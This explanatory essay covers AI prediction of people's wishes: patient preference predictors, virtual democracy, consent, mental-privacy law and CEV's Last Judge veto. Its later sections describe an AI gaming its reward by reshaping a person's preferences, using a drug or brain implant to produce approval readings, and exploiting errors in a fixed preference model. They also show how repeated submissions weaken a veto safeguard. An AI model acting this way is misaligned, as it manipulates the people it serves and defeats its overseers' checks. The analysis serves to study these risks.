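A doctor also has to consider how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let $q$ be the probability that the patient would refuse treatment. Let $L$ be the harm of withholding treatment from someone who wanted it, and $T$ the harm of treating someone who would have refused. Withholding treatment does less expected harm when $(1-q)L < qT$, which means

$$q > \frac{L}{L+T}.$$

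If letting a woman die against her wishes is four times as bad as keeping her alive against them, $q$ has to exceed 80%, so the 75% from the coma survey would not be enough. But a woman who dreads living on a machine might think being kept alive against her wishes is worse, which would put the threshold below 50%. The doctor therefore needs to know how strongly the patient would have felt as well as which option she would have chosen.

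The data may also record the wrong thing. A post on the BMJ's blog site describes a plan to build a decision assistant for resuscitation, which soon raised the question of what to train it to predict. It could predict the instruction in the patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted, the one that patient and doctor would probably have agreed on, or whether staff would attempt resuscitation. Hospital records show the instruction and what staff did, but often not what the patient would have wanted.

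People's instructions about their care partly reflect how hospitals have treated them. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. The paper attributes this to historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A model trained on these orders might correctly predict that a Black patient would ask for every available treatment. But if he would ask because he expects doctors to give up on him too early, he might choose differently in a hospital he trusted.

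### A model of one patient

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a predictor that draws on the patient's own words. They describe a 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage who depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population-based predictor might show that most young women like her would refuse the feeding, while her own writing might suggest she would want it to continue.

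The personalized version, known as P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about her, which could include emails, health records, questionnaires, and choices she had made in exercises designed to reveal her values. Developers could give medical material more influence than her shopping history by training the model on it more often. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how certain she would be, and how she would want the decision made, including how much say her family should have.

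In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. NUS Medicine, the medical school in Singapore where some of them work, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, which is encouraging, although these participants could still state their own preferences.

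Language models have had some success predicting a person's treatment choices from a small sample of their choices. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time in two experiments. In a third, accuracy rose from 53% with 5 sample questions to 64% with 10, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes a similar test on 50 simulated patients, derived from real choices about cancer care. Each answered 48 questions comparing treatments by survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 is an old model, so newer ones may do better. But choosing between clear descriptions of two treatments is much easier than deciding whether to remove a feeding tube.

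Researchers can almost never check the predictions that matter. The patient may die without regaining the ability to decide. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the main alternative to substituted judgment, which is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. Earp and colleagues point out that changing the standard does not reveal what she would have wanted. They recommend testing predictors on hypothetical cases and, where possible, on people who are close to losing the ability to decide, whose answers can be compared with the predictions.

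### Whether an accurate prediction respects the patient

Some ethicists object that a hospital can get the right answer and still fail to respect the patient. If doctors withdraw a woman's feeding tube because most women of her age and education would refuse it, they may do what she would have wanted, but for reasons that have nothing to do with her. P4 partly answers this objection because it relies on evidence about her in particular.

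Critics add that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that hospitals do not require this of relatives. A son can report that his mother never wanted to be on a ventilator without understanding why, and most people would think that acting on his report respects her wishes. This is a good defence of using such evidence, but the son can also interpret it. He may realize that his mother was thinking of permanent ventilation and would have accepted two days of it after an operation. A model might make the same distinction, but its developers would have to show that it does so reliably.

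People may also care about how others predict their choices. A man might not want a hospital to read his old social media posts, even if they would lead it to the right treatment. Earp and colleagues would let people decline a P4 or limit which data it uses. They also cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. This suggests that many people want their family to decide mainly because they expect relatives to know their wishes. A more accurate program would not satisfy the roughly one-fifth who want their family involved anyway.

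*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient left clear evidence of her wishes, doctors could read it themselves, and if she left none, a model trained on her shopping history and jokes would have little relevant information. A model might still help if she left relevant remarks in 10,000 emails that no relative has time to read. But nobody has yet shown that such remarks are common enough, or that a model would interpret them correctly.

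Funer and Hempeler worry that enthusiasm for prediction will distract from helping people state their wishes while they can. The same technology could also help with that. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a P4 draft a person's instructions in advance. She could then correct and approve the draft before anyone needs it, so that it records her stated wishes rather than a prediction of them.

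### Models that vote

*Virtual democracy* uses individual models for group decisions. Researchers first ask each voter to choose between pairs of options and fit a model to the answers. In a simple version, the model for person $i$ scores an option by adding up its features $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each multiplied by a weight that reflects how much the person seems to care about it:

$$u_i(x) = w_{i1}x_1 + w_{i2}x_2 + \dots$$

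When a new case comes up, each model ranks the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The voters don't have to do anything, so the system can make many decisions a day.

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed such a system with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food from shops to organizations that feed people. Choosing where each donation goes can be difficult because the nearest organization may not be the neediest. Staff, volunteers, donors and people from the recipient organizations compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received a donation. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare it with the model fitted to their choices, and decide which should represent them. Most chose the fitted model.

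The participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs. Their confidence is a useful check, but a person can approve a model that will vote differently than she would in an unusual case. When the researchers ran the system on past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than the charity's staff had, without making deliveries less efficient. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the largest share to the staff. The system only gave staff a ranked list of recipients, so a person could still overrule the models.

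The version built from the Moral Machine website was far larger and much less personal. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) used 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors about whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everyone. Each visitor made only about 14 choices on average, from which the researchers estimated weights on more than 20 features. They then averaged the individual models into one. This made decisions faster, but it also meant that a car would use a model of a generic human instead of a vote among the individual models. Visitors had answered questions about imaginary accidents and had not authorized anyone to use their answers to decide real ones.

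Voting can cancel out independent errors in the models, though not shared ones. If 60% of voters prefer option A and each model has an 80% chance of predicting its voter's choice, about 56% of the models will vote for A, so A should still win if there are enough voters.

The choice of voters can matter as much as the accuracy of their models. *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, *jury learning*, which predicts how individual raters would judge whether an online comment is toxic. The user chooses what kinds of people make up a jury, and the system draws matching raters from the data and predicts their votes. It repeats the draw many times so that one unusual jury does not decide the result. In a field test, users' juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on 14% of comments. The juries and the classifier disagreed most often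 about contentious subjects such as racism and suicide, and least often about harmless comments and obvious slurs.

### Why a predicted yes is not consent

Suppose a model predicts with certainty that Ruth would sell her house for $400,000. A buyer who moves in and leaves the money on the table has given her a price she would have accepted, but he has still taken her house. If Ruth agreed to a sale, she would be giving him a right to it. She could also have refused for a silly reason, or for no reason at all. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind of contract.

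Acting on predicted consent can still be right. Paramedics treat unconscious strangers because they cannot ask for consent, waiting would be dangerous, and almost everyone would want the treatment. Patients who wake up can complain or refuse further care. The argument for predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes is similar, though she may never be able to complain.

This argument is harder to apply to an AI that acts for everyone. Nobody can tell the AI what they would want after another fifty years of growing up, so it would have to predict that. But most adults can say whether they want an AI to make such a prediction, and whether they would accept the result. Being unable to ask the first question does not excuse the builders for not asking the other two. Some people would refuse, and the AI would affect them anyway. Governments face the same problem, and they claim legitimacy from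 elections and courts rather than from every citizen's agreement.

A perfect election forecast would not adequately replace the election. Voters could no longer surprise everyone, and the losing side would have only the forecaster's word that it had lost. Yudkowsky similarly writes that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He would give a CEV system more latitude, but if it overrode people's protests because of their extrapolated volitions, it would look to them much like that politician.

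### The right to refuse a scan

Scanning requires consent earlier, before the AI has any data. With current technology, people can often defeat a scan by not cooperating. MIT's *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on connecting AI to the brain, describes a 2023 decoder by Tang and colleagues that used fMRI to reconstruct the rough meaning of language in people's minds. The decoder needed long training with each person, transferred poorly to others, and failed when people deliberately thought about something else. The essay also describes an implant that decodes inner speech only after its user thinks of a passphrase.

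These protections may work less well against a scanner that measures value. A woman can hide the story in her head by counting backwards, but she may not be able to suppress her first reaction to a photograph. Better decoders may also need less training and less cooperation. That is why some lawyers and ethicists want legal rights to mental privacy, often called *neurorights*.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard on the subject. It calls for free and informed consent and protection of mental privacy, and warns against using the technology to monitor employees. It is not legally binding, so its effect depends on how governments act on it.

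Some binding law already exists. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, but it covers neural data only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify people. The law might therefore not apply to an AI company that used neural data only to learn what people value. California's law has no such limit, but it mainly lets people restrict how companies use sensitive data after collecting it.

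California's definition of neural data covers measurements of the nervous system but not anything a company infers from other information. If a company uses both a brain scan and a model trained on Ruth's emails to infer that she dislikes her brother, only the scan counts as neural data. The inference from her emails may still be personal information under the state's general privacy rules, which give it weaker protection. A generic model that predicts the same thing about women like her may not contain any data about her.

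Ruth's right to refuse a scan therefore does not give her a right to avoid prediction. If she refuses, the AI can still use its default for someone like her, so refusing protects her privacy but makes the prediction less accurate. She might reasonably also want the right to make certain decisions herself, even when the AI thinks it knows the answer.

### Who can correct a wrong prediction

People can correct a model only if they can see what it has inferred about them. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants make choices from which a model infers what they care about. In one version of the experiment, they read the model's three main inferences in ordinary language and confirm or remove each one. Participants also see profiles of what they supposedly like most and least, and rate predictions about choices they have not yet made. Both checks are useful because a profile can seem right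 and still predict badly.

Someone's approval of their profile is, on its own, weak evidence that it is accurate. The men who were handed the wrong photograph explained a choice they had never made, and people may accept a flattering but mistaken profile just as easily. Concrete cases are probably a better test. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Foong and colleagues had 15 people train an AI agent to make medical decisions for them by working through five scenarios. Nine revised at least one preference along the way. One had set the importance of pain and of cost at 5, then lowered both to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be a burden that merely prolonged life. A system that copied the original settings would have relied on preferences this participant no longer held.

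CEV has much less room for this kind of correction. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper includes a safeguard called the *Last Judge*, a person who would look at the predicted result before the AI acts on it. The Last Judge could approve or veto the result but not change it, for the same reason that the programmers must not keep adjusting it.

A veto helps most against obvious disasters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the result is terrible, and that the Last Judge stops 70% of terrible results and 10% of good ones. After approval, the chance that the result is terrible is

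$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.25.$$

The judge has halved the risk, but one in four approved results would still be terrible. Repeated attempts weaken the safeguard. If the underlying method always produces terrible results, the judge has a 30% chance of approving the first one. If the programmers can submit up to three different results, the judge has a 66% chance of approving at least one.

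The Last Judge is also looking at the future of billions of strangers, and although she can stop the AI on their behalf, she cannot consent for them. She might notice that everyone is dead but miss that the AI has misunderstood one religious community, or she might reject something good because it seems strange. The patient who edits her own instructions knows more about the relevant facts than the Last Judge does and has a better claim to decide.

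### An AI that changes what people want

An AI that acts on its predictions also changes the people it predicts, because it affects what they see, learn and get used to. The discussion so far has assumed that they stay the same. Such an AI can satisfy a person's preference either by providing what she wants or by changing her preference to fit what it provides.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues describe the problem mathematically. As Shen and colleagues explain in their summary, the model includes a person's mental state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI that tries to satisfy whatever she wants at each moment maximizes

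$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is its action at time $t$ and $R_{\theta_t}$ is how she rates that action in her mental state at the time. Because its earlier actions affect $\theta_t$, the AI can improve its total by changing the person who gives the ratings.

Suppose an AI chooses what Ruth does each evening for 100 days. She rates a novel at 6 and an angry political video at 3. If she gets novels every evening, the total is 600. But if ten evenings of videos would make her rate them at 9 from then on, the total for videos is

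$$10 \times 3 + 90 \times 9 = 840.$$

The AI will choose the videos. Training by trial and error could reward this pattern even if the AI neither intends to manipulate Ruth nor represents her preferences. The videos are worth 300 and the novels 600 by the standards she started with. By her later standards, every evening of videos is worth 9, and she may be glad the AI introduced her to them.

An AI could always use a person's original standards, but then it would have no reason to help her appreciate opera or give up a prejudice. If it used her final standards, it would have an even better reason to change her. It could also act only when every version of her would approve, but it could then often do little. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards and found that each either allowed influence that people would not want or was too cautious. They concluded that there may be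 no straightforward solution.

Extrapolated volition does not automatically avoid the problem. If an AI calculated people's volitions once and never updated them, early mistakes would remain. If it recalculated them after years of influencing what people read and whom they met, it would be extrapolating from people it had helped to shape. It might then do best by its own measure if it made people easy to satisfy and inclined to agree with one another.

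### Live scans, stored scans and fixed models

How the AI gets its information about Ruth determines what it can gain by influencing her.

| Source of information | What the AI can gain by influencing | What happens if Ruth changes her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Live scans | Ruth's wants, or the reading itself | The AI can respond at once, but it may have caused the change |
| Stored scans | Nothing, since the scans stay the same | The AI keeps acting on her old wishes |
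| A fixed model | Nothing, but it can look for plans that the model overrates | The AI keeps following the model |

The feedback problem is worst with live scans. A drug might strengthen the signal that the AI treats as approval without giving Ruth anything she values. Some implants for Parkinson's disease already control symptoms by reading brain activity and adjusting their electrical stimulation in response. An AI rewarded for a high reading could use a similar device to produce that reading directly. The advantage of live scans is that they could reveal within seconds that Ruth hates what the AI is doing.

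With stored scans, the AI cannot raise its score by changing Ruth, because the scans will not change with her. But if she was lonely or ill when researchers scanned her, the AI may keep treating her wishes from that week as permanent. She may also find it hard to withdraw her consent, because a model that has learned from her scan may keep some of the information even after a company deletes the scan.

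A fixed model removes the same incentive, but a powerful AI can exploit its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest-scoring plan will on average look about $3.2\sigma$ better than it is. An AI that searches through more plans will find larger errors. Developers could keep correcting the model with people's recent choices, but if the AI has influenced those choices, the feedback problem returns with a delay.

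One precaution would be to keep an old scan or model of Ruth and compare it with her current wishes. If they differ a lot, she may have learned something important or the AI may have worn her down, so the difference alone would not show which to follow. The AI should then stop trying to influence her on that subject, and someone with nothing to gain from her answer should ask her what happened.
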